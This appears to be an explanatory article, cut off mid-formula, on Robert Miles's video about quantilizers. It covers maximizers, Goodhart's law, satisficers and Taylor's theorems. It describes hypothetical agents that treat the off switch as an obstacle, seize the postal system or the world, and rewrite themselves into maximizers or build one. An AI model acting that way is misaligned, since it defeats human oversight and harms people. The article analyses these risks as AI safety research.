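# Robert Miles's video "Quantilizers: AI That Doesn't Try Too Hard"

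## Why is an AI that maximizes a goal dangerous, and why do simple limits fail?

"Quantilizers: AI That Doesn't Try Too Hard" is a 2020 YouTube video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety research to a general audience. It covers the quantilizer, researcher Jessica Taylor's design for an AI agent that picks at random among the better actions in a trusted range instead of always taking the single best one. Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos for the channel Computerphile. His own channel had 145,000 subscribers, according to Soroush Pour's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* (2024). Patreon donors and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund pay for his work, so he does not need advertising money. He told Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (May 2021) that he releases videos slowly and irregularly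 because he wants each one to be the best on its subject. The quantilizer video is the second of a pair, following "Maximizers and Satisficers" (2019), which explains the problem with agents that maximize and two simple ways to restrain them.

### The stamp collector

Miles's standard example is an AI that collects stamps, which he presented on Computerphile on June 17, 2015 (TheTVDB, *Deadly Truth of General AI?*, 2020). The computer scientist Nick Hay describes the machine's design in a short text, "The Stamp Collecting Device" (reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.*). For one year, the device can send and receive data over the internet. It contains a model of the world that predicts the results of any sequence of messages it might send. It goes through every possible sequence, counts the stamps its owner would have at the end, and sends the sequence with the highest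 count.

The standard vocabulary fits this machine easily. A utility function, written U, is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it; here the number is simply the count of stamps. Since no model predicts perfectly, an action leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

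E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o of the action a.

An action with an even chance of 10 stamps or none has an expected utility of 5. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Saying that the device "wants" something is shorthand. It ranks sequences by how many stamps they produce and outputs the top one. Hay imagines a reader objecting that the device would surely see that its owner never meant it to infect the internet, or would be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He answers that the design has no step where such a thought could occur.

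That ranking is dangerous because resources are scarce. Miles argued on Clearer Thinking that money, time, matter and energy are all limited, so almost everything trades off against almost everything else, and a smarter agent finds more ways to make the trade. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 stamps and harms nobody, while another yields 1,001 and ruins the postal service. The maximizer takes the second, however bad the ruin, because U gives the harm no weight. Miles made the same point with a company's bank balance, arguing that in almost any tolerable state of the world, something could still be sacrificed for a little more money. The abstract of Taylor's paper describes a maximizer that trades on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes that abstract in *New paper*, its announcement of the design.

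Miles doubted that designers could ever finish adding the missing things to the utility function. He said that designers of reward functions often do work this way, watching what goes wrong, patching it and watching again. But if the function protects the twenty things they care about most, the twenty-first is "still fair game". Designers also can't count on correcting the system after they see it misbehave. A machine that is switched off collects no stamps, so an agent that reasons about the world at large would treat the off switch as an obstacle to plan around. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, doesn't pose this problem because it considers only the game on the board, not whether it might be switched off.

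### Goodhart's law

A utility function can go wrong by leaving something out, but it can also refer to the right thing and measure it badly. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure. Miles's example is the school exam. At first, the results are a fairly good measure of who has learned the material. Once places and careers depend on them, students train for the exam itself, and the school ends up with people who are good at taking tests.

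The law is a serious problem for having a machine learn the utility function from human judgments, which would otherwise be the natural alternative to writing one by hand. Miles compared this with image recognition. A program trained on labelled photographs can tell dogs from cats, but if another process searches for the image that the program scores as most dog-like, the result looks nothing like a dog. The search has moved to images whose scores the training data did not constrain. He also mentioned a well-known photograph of a panda to which researchers added a faint, carefully chosen pattern. People see no difference, but the classifier labels the altered picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. A powerful agent looking for the action with the highest predicted human approval would be doing the same kind of search, and could reach actions no human has ever taken or judged.

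Counting stamps is a decent measure of a collector's satisfaction for choices collectors normally face, such as which auction to bid in. It fails for the actions that yield the most stamps, which are the ones a maximizer always chooses. The forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as an attempt to reduce the harm from this kind of failure, known as Goodhart's law.

Miles conceded to Greenberg that nothing real behaves like a perfect maximizer. No real system can compute the expected utility of every possible action, and he was reluctant even to describe what a perfect maximizer would do, since any plan a person can think of is probably not the optimal one. But if maximizing is the ideal that engineers are approximating, these problems get worse as the approximation improves. That is a reason to look for a different ideal, though it doesn't establish when, or at what level of ability, an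 actual system becomes dangerous.

### Capping the utility

If the problem is that more stamps are always better, capping the utility seems to be enough to fix it. Utility could equal the number of stamps up to 100 and stay at 100 beyond that, so turning the world into stamps would be worth no more than collecting 100 of them.

Greenberg raised this fix with Miles on Clearer Thinking, using a million dollars instead of stamps. Miles replied that if the agent could be certain of its results, a vast range of actions would reach the cap, including theft and hacking, and the utility function would rate them the same as honest work. In practice the agent is never certain, and the cap fails because "there's no cap on the available certainty". A plan that will very probably bring in the million has an expected utility slightly below a million, and any step that makes success more likely raises it,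 so the agent goes back to maximizing, this time its own confidence of success.

Suppose an agent's goal is to get 100 stamps, its utility is capped at 100, and a plan that fails yields zero. This example is not from the video or the interview.

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected utility | Passes a threshold of 95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one order | 97% | 97 | Yes |
| Place duplicate orders | 99.9% | 99.9 | Yes |
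| Seize the postal system | 99.9999% | 99.9999 | Yes |

The maximizer seizes the postal system. Its gain over duplicate orders is 0.0999, about a tenth of one stamp, but a maximizer has no notion of a gain too small to bother with. (The last column belongs to the second repair, below.)

Miles said this behaviour could take two forms. The agent may aim for somewhere between a billion and a trillion dollars to be sure of getting the one million, or it may be uncertain of its count and build "a whole bunch of redundant machinery to check and check again". Greenberg added that this seems unnatural until one pictures a system that cares about only one thing and so has no other use for its time.

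The cap does help. Without it, a 1% chance of a trillion stamps has an expected utility of ten billion, so the agent would gamble on almost any takeover, however unlikely to work. With the cap, the same gamble is worth 1, far less than an ordinary order. A capped maximizer therefore chooses a drastic plan only when it is more reliable than modest ones, and it often might not be, because many people would resist. The example above assumes that seizing the post is the most reliable plan. Greater ability would make the seizure more likely to succeed, but it would also let the agent be surer that its ordinary order had arrived, so it need not settle which plan is more reliable. Because the cap does not penalize the seizure itself, safety depends on which plan is more likely to succeed, and the designers neither set nor know those probabilities.

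### Settling for good enough

The second repair is to replace the maximizer with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold, even if it isn't the best one. The word comes from Herbert Simon. As Campbell recounts in *Maximizers vs. Satisficers*, Simon argued that real decisions have too many variables for people to optimize, so they should search for a good-enough option and take it.

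With a threshold of 95, the stamp-collecting satisficer may place one order and stop, since it has no reason to chase the last tenth of a stamp. But all three plans in the table pass, and the satisficer treats all passing plans as equally good. Its choice depends on something outside the definition, such as which plan its search finds first. A machine might search differently from a person, who would think of the single order first.

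It also matters whether the limit applies to expected utility or to the utility of each outcome. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that is satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips, such as a 90% chance of ten. A commenter pointed out that this agent would also accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly end up with nothing. Capping the utility of each outcome at 9 before averaging prevents this, because 10^101 paperclips would then count for only 9.

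Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer able to alter its own program can easily pass any achievable threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. He reasons that the expected value of U is at least as high when an agent maximizes U as when an otherwise equal agent satisfices it, because the satisficer will sometimes make a decision that yields less. (He sets aside the case where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) If the satisficer's own strategy would be complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier route. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very well-programmed criteria rule out such a rewrite.

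Several commenters asked why an agent that is already satisfied would bother to rewrite itself as a maximizer. The best answer came from a commenter called BruceyB, who described a game show. Sally the satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since it meets her threshold, so her expected result before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected result to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 and meets the threshold.

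Sally has this difficulty because she decides one move at a time. Others in the discussion noted that an agent that chose a whole strategy at the start could commit to refusing the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this as support for his argument, since such an agent already acts like a maximizer. That is true in Sally's game, where only the best strategy is good enough, but when several strategies are good enough, the agent can still pick a modest one.

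The inequality therefore proves less than Armstrong concludes. It shows that becoming a maximizer is always an acceptable option when the threshold is within reach, and sometimes the only one, but not that a satisficer will choose it. In the stamp example, a single order already clears 95, so the agent needs nothing cleverer. If the threshold rises to 99.99, both kinds of order fail, and the agent again has reason to use drastic methods. A low threshold is safer but makes the agent less useful. Even then, the agent might build a separate maximizer and leave its own program alone. MIRI also raises this objection, noting that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice.

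Another commenter disputed the definition, arguing that if being satisfied is part of what the agent wants, it belongs in the utility function, and the agent no longer wants to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, which is the same as the first repair.

A more hopeful suggestion in the same discussion was to make the agent satisfice, or reach an acceptable level, on hundreds of separate human concerns at once. Such an agent could not easily wreck a concern its designers forgot, because that concern is probably connected to some of the others. This is a fair reply to Miles's point about the twenty-first item on the list, but it relies on a guess about how closely human values are connected, and an agent with enough options might find a plan that satisfies the listed concerns while wrecking the forgotten one.

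One commenter observed that a satisficer is not well defined until someone specifies how it chooses among acceptable plans, and that a good enough rule might make it safe. Someone replied that defining "safe" for this purpose is probably as hard as writing a safe utility function. Taylor's design, which MIRI presents as a formal version of satisficing, instead chooses among good plans according to how likely a trusted source, such as a human, would be to take each one.

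## How does the video say a quantilizer works, and what worries does it raise?

Miles introduces Taylor's design with a simpler idea, a machine that predicts what a human would do if someone asked for stamps, and then does it. Nobody has to write a utility function for this machine, which avoids the risk of leaving something out. Most people who want stamps buy some. They don't infect the internet, partly because they care about other things and partly because they wouldn't know how. A machine that reproduces their behaviour won't infect it either, whatever its own goals are.

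A prediction of this kind is a list of probabilities. One collector orders from a website, another asks relatives to save their envelopes, and a few do something odd. The base distribution, γ, gives every possible action the probability that a human would take it, and an imitator draws one action at random with those probabilities. If γ very accurately described one particular person at one particular moment, a single action would have nearly all the probability, leaving nothing to select from. It is easier to think of γ as covering many people, or one person who could have thought of any of several plans.

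Miles objects that an AI that imitates people is no safer than they are, and little more capable. If one collector in a thousand would steal the stamps, the imitator steals them in one run out of a thousand. It also makes mistakes as often as collectors do. A copy of a person might be faster or cheaper, but it would come up with the same plans, and people usually want a powerful AI to do things they can't manage by themselves.

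Some researchers doubt that a very good imitator would be as safe as the people it copies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments concern a dangerous subroutine inside the trained program rather than the human behaviour it learned from. Cohen and Hutter conclude that advanced imitators would probably not cause extinction. This supports imitation as a starting point, but it doesn't rule out lesser harms, since an imitator that never threatens humanity could still commit ordinary crimes as often as people do.

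### Ranking, cutting and sampling

A quantilizer starts from γ and uses the utility function to improve on it. Miles presents it as a mixture of imitation and maximization, and MIRI similarly calls it a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The number q, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the mixture. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with γ, the probability that a human would take each action.
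2. Work out the expected utility of every action and rank the actions from best to worst.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the human probabilities, until the total reaches q. Keep the actions up to that point and set the probability of all the others to zero.
4. Divide the probabilities that remain by q, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Draw one action at random with the new probabilities, and do it.

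The share q is a fraction of the total probability, not of the number of actions. For example, a list might contain a million outlandish plans, which a human would choose with a combined probability of 0.001, and three ordinary plans, which share the rest. If the outlandish plans yield the most stamps, the top tenth of the list by number contains only outlandish plans. In the top tenth by probability, they have a combined chance of 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, and the ordinary plans have the other 99%.

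Usually the running total doesn't land exactly on q, because some action straddles the cut. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives that action whatever probability is left over. With Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, the full rule is:

- Q(a) = γ(a) / q, for every action above the cut;
- Q(a) = 1 − (the sum of Q over the actions above), for the action on the cut;
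- Q(a) = 0, for every action below it.

Where two actions have the same expected utility, their order is arbitrary.

At q = 1 the procedure cuts nothing, so the quantilizer is an imitator. As q shrinks towards 0, only the best actions survive and the quantilizer approaches a maximizer. Carey adds that it approaches the best action only among those with some probability in the base distribution. An action that no human would ever take has a γ of zero, and zero divided by q is still zero, however small q becomes. A true maximizer has no such restriction. But if γ gives every possible action at least a tiny probability, the restriction excludes nothing, and a small enough q brings back the original problem.

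Setting some probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest is called conditioning. For a 0.1-quantilizer, this gives the same result as watching a human attempt the task a great many times, keeping the tenth of attempts that score highest on U, and copying one of those at random. This is why Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer. A generative model is a program that produces new examples like the ones it learned from.

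To illustrate this advantage, the video describes a human who keeps ordering stamps with the wrong card number. An imitator would copy that mistake as often as humans make it. But the order brings in no stamps, so it ranks at or near the bottom and the cut removes it, even if the designers never anticipated the error or wrote a rule against it.

### Seven ways to get stamps

The table below applies the procedure to seven plans, ordered from the highest expected number of stamps to the lowest. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the video. The "Human" column is γ.

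| Plan | Human (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world for stamps | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Build a maximizing AI | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Buy and sort bulk collections | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bargain with a closing dealer | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy online | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
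| Ask friends | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the wrong card | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **The two dangerous plans together** | **0.1%** | **0.2%** | **1%** | **10%** | **100%** |

At q = 0.1, the cut falls just below the closing dealer because the human probabilities of the top four plans add up to exactly 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 makes each of these plans ten times as likely. At q = 0.5, the cut falls within the 0.60 probability of buying online. The four plans above it take up 0.1 of the 0.5, which leaves 0.4 for buying online, and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.80. This mild quantilizer buys online more often than a human does because it never asks friends or fumbles with the card.

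At q = 0.9, the cut removes only the wrong card, and the chance of a dangerous plan rises slightly, from 0.1% to 0.11%.

The trade-off between stamps and safety gets worse as q gets smaller. Suppose the bulk collections yield 5,000 stamps, the dealer 1,000, the website 200, friends 50 and the wrong card none. Counting only the stamps from these harmless plans, the human gets 385 on average. The 0.1-quantilizer gets 0.39 × 5,000 + 0.60 × 1,000 = 2,550, more than six times as many, but is ten times as likely to pick a dangerous plan. At q = 0.01 the average is 4,500, which is less than double, while the chance of a dangerous plan rises tenfold again. At q = 0.001 only dangerous plans remain. Other numbers would change where the turning point falls, but the average from harmless plans can never exceed the yield of the best one, while the chance of a dangerous plan keeps rising to certainty as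 q falls.

Because a quantilizer chooses its plan by sampling, it never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a limit that Carey proves from the definition. An agent that always took the plan at some fixed point in the ranking, such as the one that beats 95% of human attempts, would raise that plan's probability from whatever it was for humans to 100%. If that plan did some harm that U doesn't measure, the harm would be certain.

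### The plans at the top of the ranking

A quantilizer removes only the plans that yield few stamps. These include most human blunders, but a plan to take over the world for stamps yields more than any other, so it is never removed. Miles worries that such extreme plans stay in the distribution and that quantilizing multiplies their probability by 1/q. Very few people would do something terrible to get stamps, but a quantilizer copies those few more often than an imitator would.

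MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness. If that strategy is unlikely under γ, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it than a maximizer, which would certainly adopt it if it ranked first. But the quantilizer is still more likely to adopt it than a human is. At q = 0.1 in the table, the chance of a dangerous plan is 1% for the quantilizer, 100% for the maximizer and 0.1% for the human.

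Multiplying the human probability of an action by 10 or 1,000 matters only if that probability is already large enough. Hay's stamp-collecting device does its damage by sending a precise sequence of messages that a person would hardly ever produce. Someone hitting letter keys at random has about one chance in 10^1415 of typing a particular string of 1,000 letters. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives one chance in 10^1412, which is still too small to worry about. So quantilizing protects strongly against strategies that no human would think of, but much less against the bad things that people already do.

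A takeover that a human might attempt would also probably fail. It tops the table only because U has no upper limit. If utility were capped at 100 stamps, a plan so unlikely to work would be worth less than an ordinary online order, so it would rank far lower and the cut at q = 0.1 would remove it. The cap wasn't enough to make a maximizer safe, but it helps more with a quantilizer, which never picks a plan below the cut. The cap doesn't help against a dangerous plan that is likely to work.

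A quantilizer could discard the top few percent of the distribution as well as the bottom. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* considers this a good idea that is hard to prove anything about, and notes that the video does not discuss it.

### A human might build a maximizer

Miles also worries that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, which would take no malice. A person who wants a lot of stamps and knows how to program might build an AI to collect them, and that AI might be a maximizer. Building a maximizer is therefore one of the actions in γ, and it ranks near the top because a working maximizer would collect an enormous number of stamps. If the quantilizer built one, doing so once would be enough, because q limits the quantilizer's own choices but not the machine it builds.

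MIRI had answered the same worry about satisficers in its 2015 announcement by arguing that maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer has no threshold to pass. It samples from a fixed set of probabilities, so the chance that it builds a maximizer depends on how often humans do. If the quantilizer treats delegating to a maximizer as bizarre, it will avoid it, even when the maximizer would score higher on the quantilizer's own utility function.

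"Bizarre" can only mean here that γ gives the action a low probability, since the procedure has no other test for strangeness. In the table, a human builds a maximizing AI 9 times in 10,000, which most people would call bizarre for a stamp collector. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer builds one 0.9% of the time, so the reply more or less holds. But it does so 9% of the time at q = 0.01 and 90% of the time at q = 0.001, where it normally takes an action that would be bizarre for a human.

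So p, the probability that a human would delegate, must be low compared with q. If the whole action lies above the cutoff, the quantilizer delegates with probability p/q. To keep that probability below one in a million at q = 0.1, p must be below one in ten million. The quantilizer avoids delegating in every case, as MIRI's wording suggests, only if p is exactly zero. The reply does show an advantage over the satisficer, whose definition sets no limit on how often it builds a maximizer.

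The size of p depends on whose behaviour γ describes. Among stamp collectors in 1950, it would have been zero. Among machine learning engineers told to get as many stamps as possible, it might be 2%, and then a 0.1-quantilizer would build a maximizer in one run out of five. This makes delegation a harder case than MIRI's cancer example, because handing a tedious job to software is normal, while hardly anyone trying to cure cancer would think of spreading another fatal disease.

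The line between ordinary software and a maximizer isn't sharp, either. Writing a program that searches auction sites for cheap stamps is ordinary, and γ would give it a fair probability. If the program searches hard enough and can take enough kinds of action, it is a maximizer, though the person writing it may not think of it as one. A γ that gives "build a maximizer" a very low probability could still give each step towards building one a fairly high probability. MIRI's reply therefore works only if γ is low for everything that amounts to delegation, however it is described. That is a much stronger condition than collectors rarely setting out to build dangerous AI.

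MIRI warned that the design is "not a magic bullet" and depends strongly on how designers specify γ. LessWrong's *Quantilization* treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design anyone could build. In the video, Miles concludes that quantilizers are progress on the problem of maximizers but not a solution to it.

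## What do the theorems on quantilizers guarantee, and on what assumptions?

The progress that Miles credits to quantilizers rests on a theorem by Taylor that compares the harm a quantilizer does with the harm done by the humans it starts from. Suppose each action a has a nonnegative hidden cost c(a), which is harm that the utility function leaves out. The theorem guarantees that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of drawing an action straight from γ, even if nobody knows c. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, for which the factor is at most 10, and a 0.01-quantilizer, for which it is at most 100.

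The proof starts from the limit on single actions, that none becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. Even the action on the cut obeys it: the probability left over for it is at most γ(a)/q, because otherwise the running total would not yet have reached q. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, since c(a) is not negative. Adding up over all actions then gives the theorem:

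Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

If c is 1 for the two dangerous stamp plans and 0 for the other five, the human's expected cost is 0.001 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is 0.01. This tenfold increase is the most the theorem allows, and it occurs because both dangerous plans are in the top tenth of the human's distribution, which the quantilizer samples from. If the only harmful plan were using the wrong card, the human's expected cost would be 0.1 and the quantilizer's would be zero.

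The theorem limits an average, so one unlucky draw can still be a catastrophe. Whether the extra stamps justify the extra risk depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose a dangerous plan leaves the owner worse off by the equivalent of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 stamps, after counting any stamps it brings in. With the same yields for the harmless plans as before, the expected results are:

| Net loss from a dangerous plan | Human | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
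|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 375 | 650 | 2,450 | 3,500 |
| 100,000 | 285 | 470 | 1,550 | −5,500 |
| 1,000,000 | −615 | −1,330 | −7,450 | −95,500 |

The boldest of these settings does best in the top row, and q = 0.1 does best in the middle row. In the bottom row, imitation beats every quantilizer, and doing nothing beats imitation. In a 2019 essay on when to use quantilization, Carey argued that it beats imitation only if some actions are both fairly common and much better than average. Otherwise, the hidden cost grows faster than the utility as q falls.

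### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that no rule can offer the same protection as a quantilizer and collect more stamps. Suppose a rule chooses actions with probabilities P(a) and keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of γ for every possible non-negative cost function. Then P(a) can't exceed γ(a)/q for any action. If it did for some action, a cost function that put all the harm on that action would make the rule's expected cost more than 1/q times that of γ.

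The rule can give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. To maximize expected utility, it should give the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Any other distribution gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is below its maximum, so moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility.

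An agent that always takes one fixed action exceeds these limits. Carey points out that penalizing an agent for unusual actions doesn't solve this, because the agent will still tend to choose whichever single action scores best after the penalty.

Randomness alone isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states of their environment. Its quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. The agent's average shortfall in true reward is close to zero when the signal is wrong in only a small fraction of states. The paper finds no comparable guarantee for two simple ways of adding randomness to a maximizer: softmax, which makes higher-scoring options more likely, and ε-greedy, which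 usually takes the best option but occasionally picks at random.

"Optimal" here means optimal against the worst possible hidden cost. A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) observed that almost any reasonable way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. The optimality theorem is therefore only as relevant as the problem it solves, in which the harm could come from any action and designers know only its average under γ.

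### Which kind of Goodhart failure this limits

In January 2016 Taylor also interpreted the design as a defence against Goodhart's law. Here U is an estimate of the true utility, and its average error over γ is at most k. An imagined opponent picks the worst true utility function within that limit. The agent's best response is a quantilizer, for some value of q, if it guarantees a result above zero. Otherwise the agent should do nothing, as in the bottom row of the table above.

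In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the same reasoning to set q. If U overestimates by at most k on average over γ, it overestimates the quantilizer's choice by at most k/q in expectation. Designers who can tolerate an expected overestimate of r should set q = k/r. For example, if k = 0.001 and r = 0.01, q is 0.1.

They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure:

- Regressional: the measure is imperfectly related to the goal, so players chosen for their height turn out less good at basketball than the general trend predicts.
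- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other, so carrying an umbrella doesn't bring rain.
- Extremal: hard optimization leads to unusual cases where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Adversarial: other agents deliberately manipulate the measure.

Quantilizing is a response to the extremal kind, since actions that are typical under γ tend to stay within the range where the measure works. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad ones. In a heap of 1,000, picking at random from the best-looking 100 raises the chance of getting the rotten apple from 1 in 1,000 to at most 1 in 100.

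The bound is much weaker protection against manipulation. Its proof uses the same hidden cost function c for the human and the quantilizer. If swindlers learn how the stamp collector ranks its options and tailor fake auctions to that ranking, the hidden cost changes in response to the agent, and past human buyers' losses no longer indicate how much the quantilizer will lose.

### Why not cut off the very top as well?

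AISafety.info favours discarding the top few percent too, but says that proving that this helps would require many extra assumptions about the utility function or γ.

If a quantilizer discards the best 1% of the distribution and keeps the rest of the top 10%, it samples from the remaining 9%, so it multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 11.1 instead of 10. If the harm could be anywhere, this makes the guarantee slightly worse and also lowers the expected utility. The stamp example, however, puts both dangerous plans in the top 0.1%, so cutting off that part would remove them.

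Cutting off the top makes sense when designers know that U becomes less reliable there. Gillen compared two kinds of knowledge they could have about U's errors. If designers know only the average distance between U and the true utility, as in Taylor's 2016 argument, the best rule is always an ordinary quantilizer. Gillen's own version assumes a probability distribution over possible utility functions and a limit on how badly that distribution fits the true one on average over γ. Designers could estimate the limit by testing on examples held out of training. Under this assumption, the best rule sometimes cuts off the top because the estimates there are too noisy.

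*AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through cases in which a very high score is a bad sign. In one, true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and each action's score includes a random error, which is much larger for some actions than for others. Expected true value is highest for actions with scores fairly close to zero. As scores rise further, it falls back towards the average for all actions, because a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

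An agent that knew all this would not need to sample. It could calculate the expected true value for each score and take the best action. According to the report, maximizing is always optimal for an agent with correct beliefs about the true utility. But if the agent's beliefs are mistaken, Goodhart's law applies again, and correct beliefs are notoriously hard to specify. I think the best argument for an ordinary quantilizer is that it needs only an average over familiar actions, which designers are more likely to have than a full account of how their measure fails.

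### The base distribution has to be safe, and varied

The limit in Taylor's theorem is a multiple of the harm in γ, so it is useful only if that harm is small. If collectors cause serious damage one time in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause it every time without exceeding the limit. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or decide on an acceptable risk. They also worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

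A quantilizer also has little to select from when it starts from an accurate prediction of one person. Suppose a program gives one collector a 0.999 probability of buying online. At q = 0.1, quantilizing can raise the combined probability of all other plans from 0.001 to at most 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 1%, so at least 99% of the time the quantilizer buys online, as the collector would. Lowering q to 0.001 would let it choose something else, but probabilities that small may reflect the program's mistakes more than anything the collector might do.

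One possible remedy is to predict the person's choice under slightly different conditions, such as with the options in another order, in a warmer room, or just after they have thought of a random word. The idea is that people often miss a good plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they rejected it. The changes can also make decisions worse, for example by leading someone to decide whether to wear a jacket based on the wrong temperature. Averaging over many people also adds variety, but γ then includes careless and dishonest people.

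### Hidden benefits break the bound

The proof assumes that the hidden cost c is never negative, so the guarantee allows U to miss harms but not benefits. Suppose two actions are equally likely under γ, and one has a hidden benefit of 1,000,000 while the other has a hidden cost of 1,000,000. A human's expected hidden cost is then zero, so the bound of 1/q times that cost is also zero. But if the harmful action ranks slightly higher on U, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes it, and its expected hidden cost is 1,000,000.

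Taylor's definition can avoid negative costs by counting only the shortfall compared with doing nothing, so a benefit counts as zero. The theorem then holds again, but its guarantee is no longer very reassuring. In the example, the human's expected cost becomes 500,000, and the theorem guarantees only that the quantilizer's expected cost will be at most 1,000,000.

Something like this could happen with ordinary actions. Small events can have large, unpredictable consequences, so an everyday choice might do great good or great harm in the distant future, and the two might roughly cancel out over many choices. Taylor was concerned that a quantilizer could keep most of the expected harm but lose the benefit that balanced it.

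In his 2019 essay, Carey worked out the best strategy under different assumptions about what U leaves out:

| What U may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harm of any size, but no benefits | Quantilize (q = 1 if U offers too little gain) |
| Benefits of any size, and harm up to a known limit | Maximize or imitate, depending on the limit |
| Harm and benefits of any size | Imitate |

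Carey considered the last row the most realistic for a fully general, autonomous agent. He thought the first row might fit some narrower tasks if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, people have expressed everything important in U or in their own behaviour, and the AI doesn't make rare, enormous benefits even rarer. He left open whether any important task meets these conditions.

### Many choices in a row

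The theorem covers a single choice, but a useful agent makes many. At q = 0.1, the stamp-collecting quantilizer has a 1% chance of picking a dangerous plan. Over 100 independent choices, its chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with about 10% for the human. If each dangerous plan adds its own harm, the bound still holds, because the expected number of such plans is 1 for the quantilizer and 0.1 for the human, a factor of ten.

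The bound fails when the agent quantilizes each choice separately and the harm comes from a combination of choices. In Taylor's example, the agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility each time. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. The agent always names two numbers above 0.875, which a random player does in one game out of 64 on average. If that combination is the harmful one, the expected cost rises by a factor of 64, rather than the factor of 8 that the bound allows. For n separate choices, the factor can reach (1/q)^n.

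The agent could instead treat the two numbers as one action and quantilize over pairs. It then samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the original limit of 8 holds. Its average total is lower, at about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizing and 1 for a random player. The limit for separate quantilizing weakens as sequences get longer. To keep a total factor of 10 over 100 separately quantilized choices, each choice would need a q of about 0.977. That removes only the worst 2% of actions, so the agent would be very close to an imitator.

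Assuming that the harms of separate decisions add up can go badly wrong, as Taylor showed with an example. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, each with probability one half under γ. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the result as software. The program could spell out a dangerous AI this way without ever making a single decision more than twice as likely as γ does. Quantilizing each decision separately would not produce that sequence, but a safety rule that assumes harms add up would allow it.

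Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 work takes up the problem of sequences directly. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. Where Taylor limits how much more often the agent takes an action than a human does, Kosoy's agent considers how much more often it visits a state. It maximizes

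expected reward − η × (the largest ratio, over all states, of its visits to the human's),

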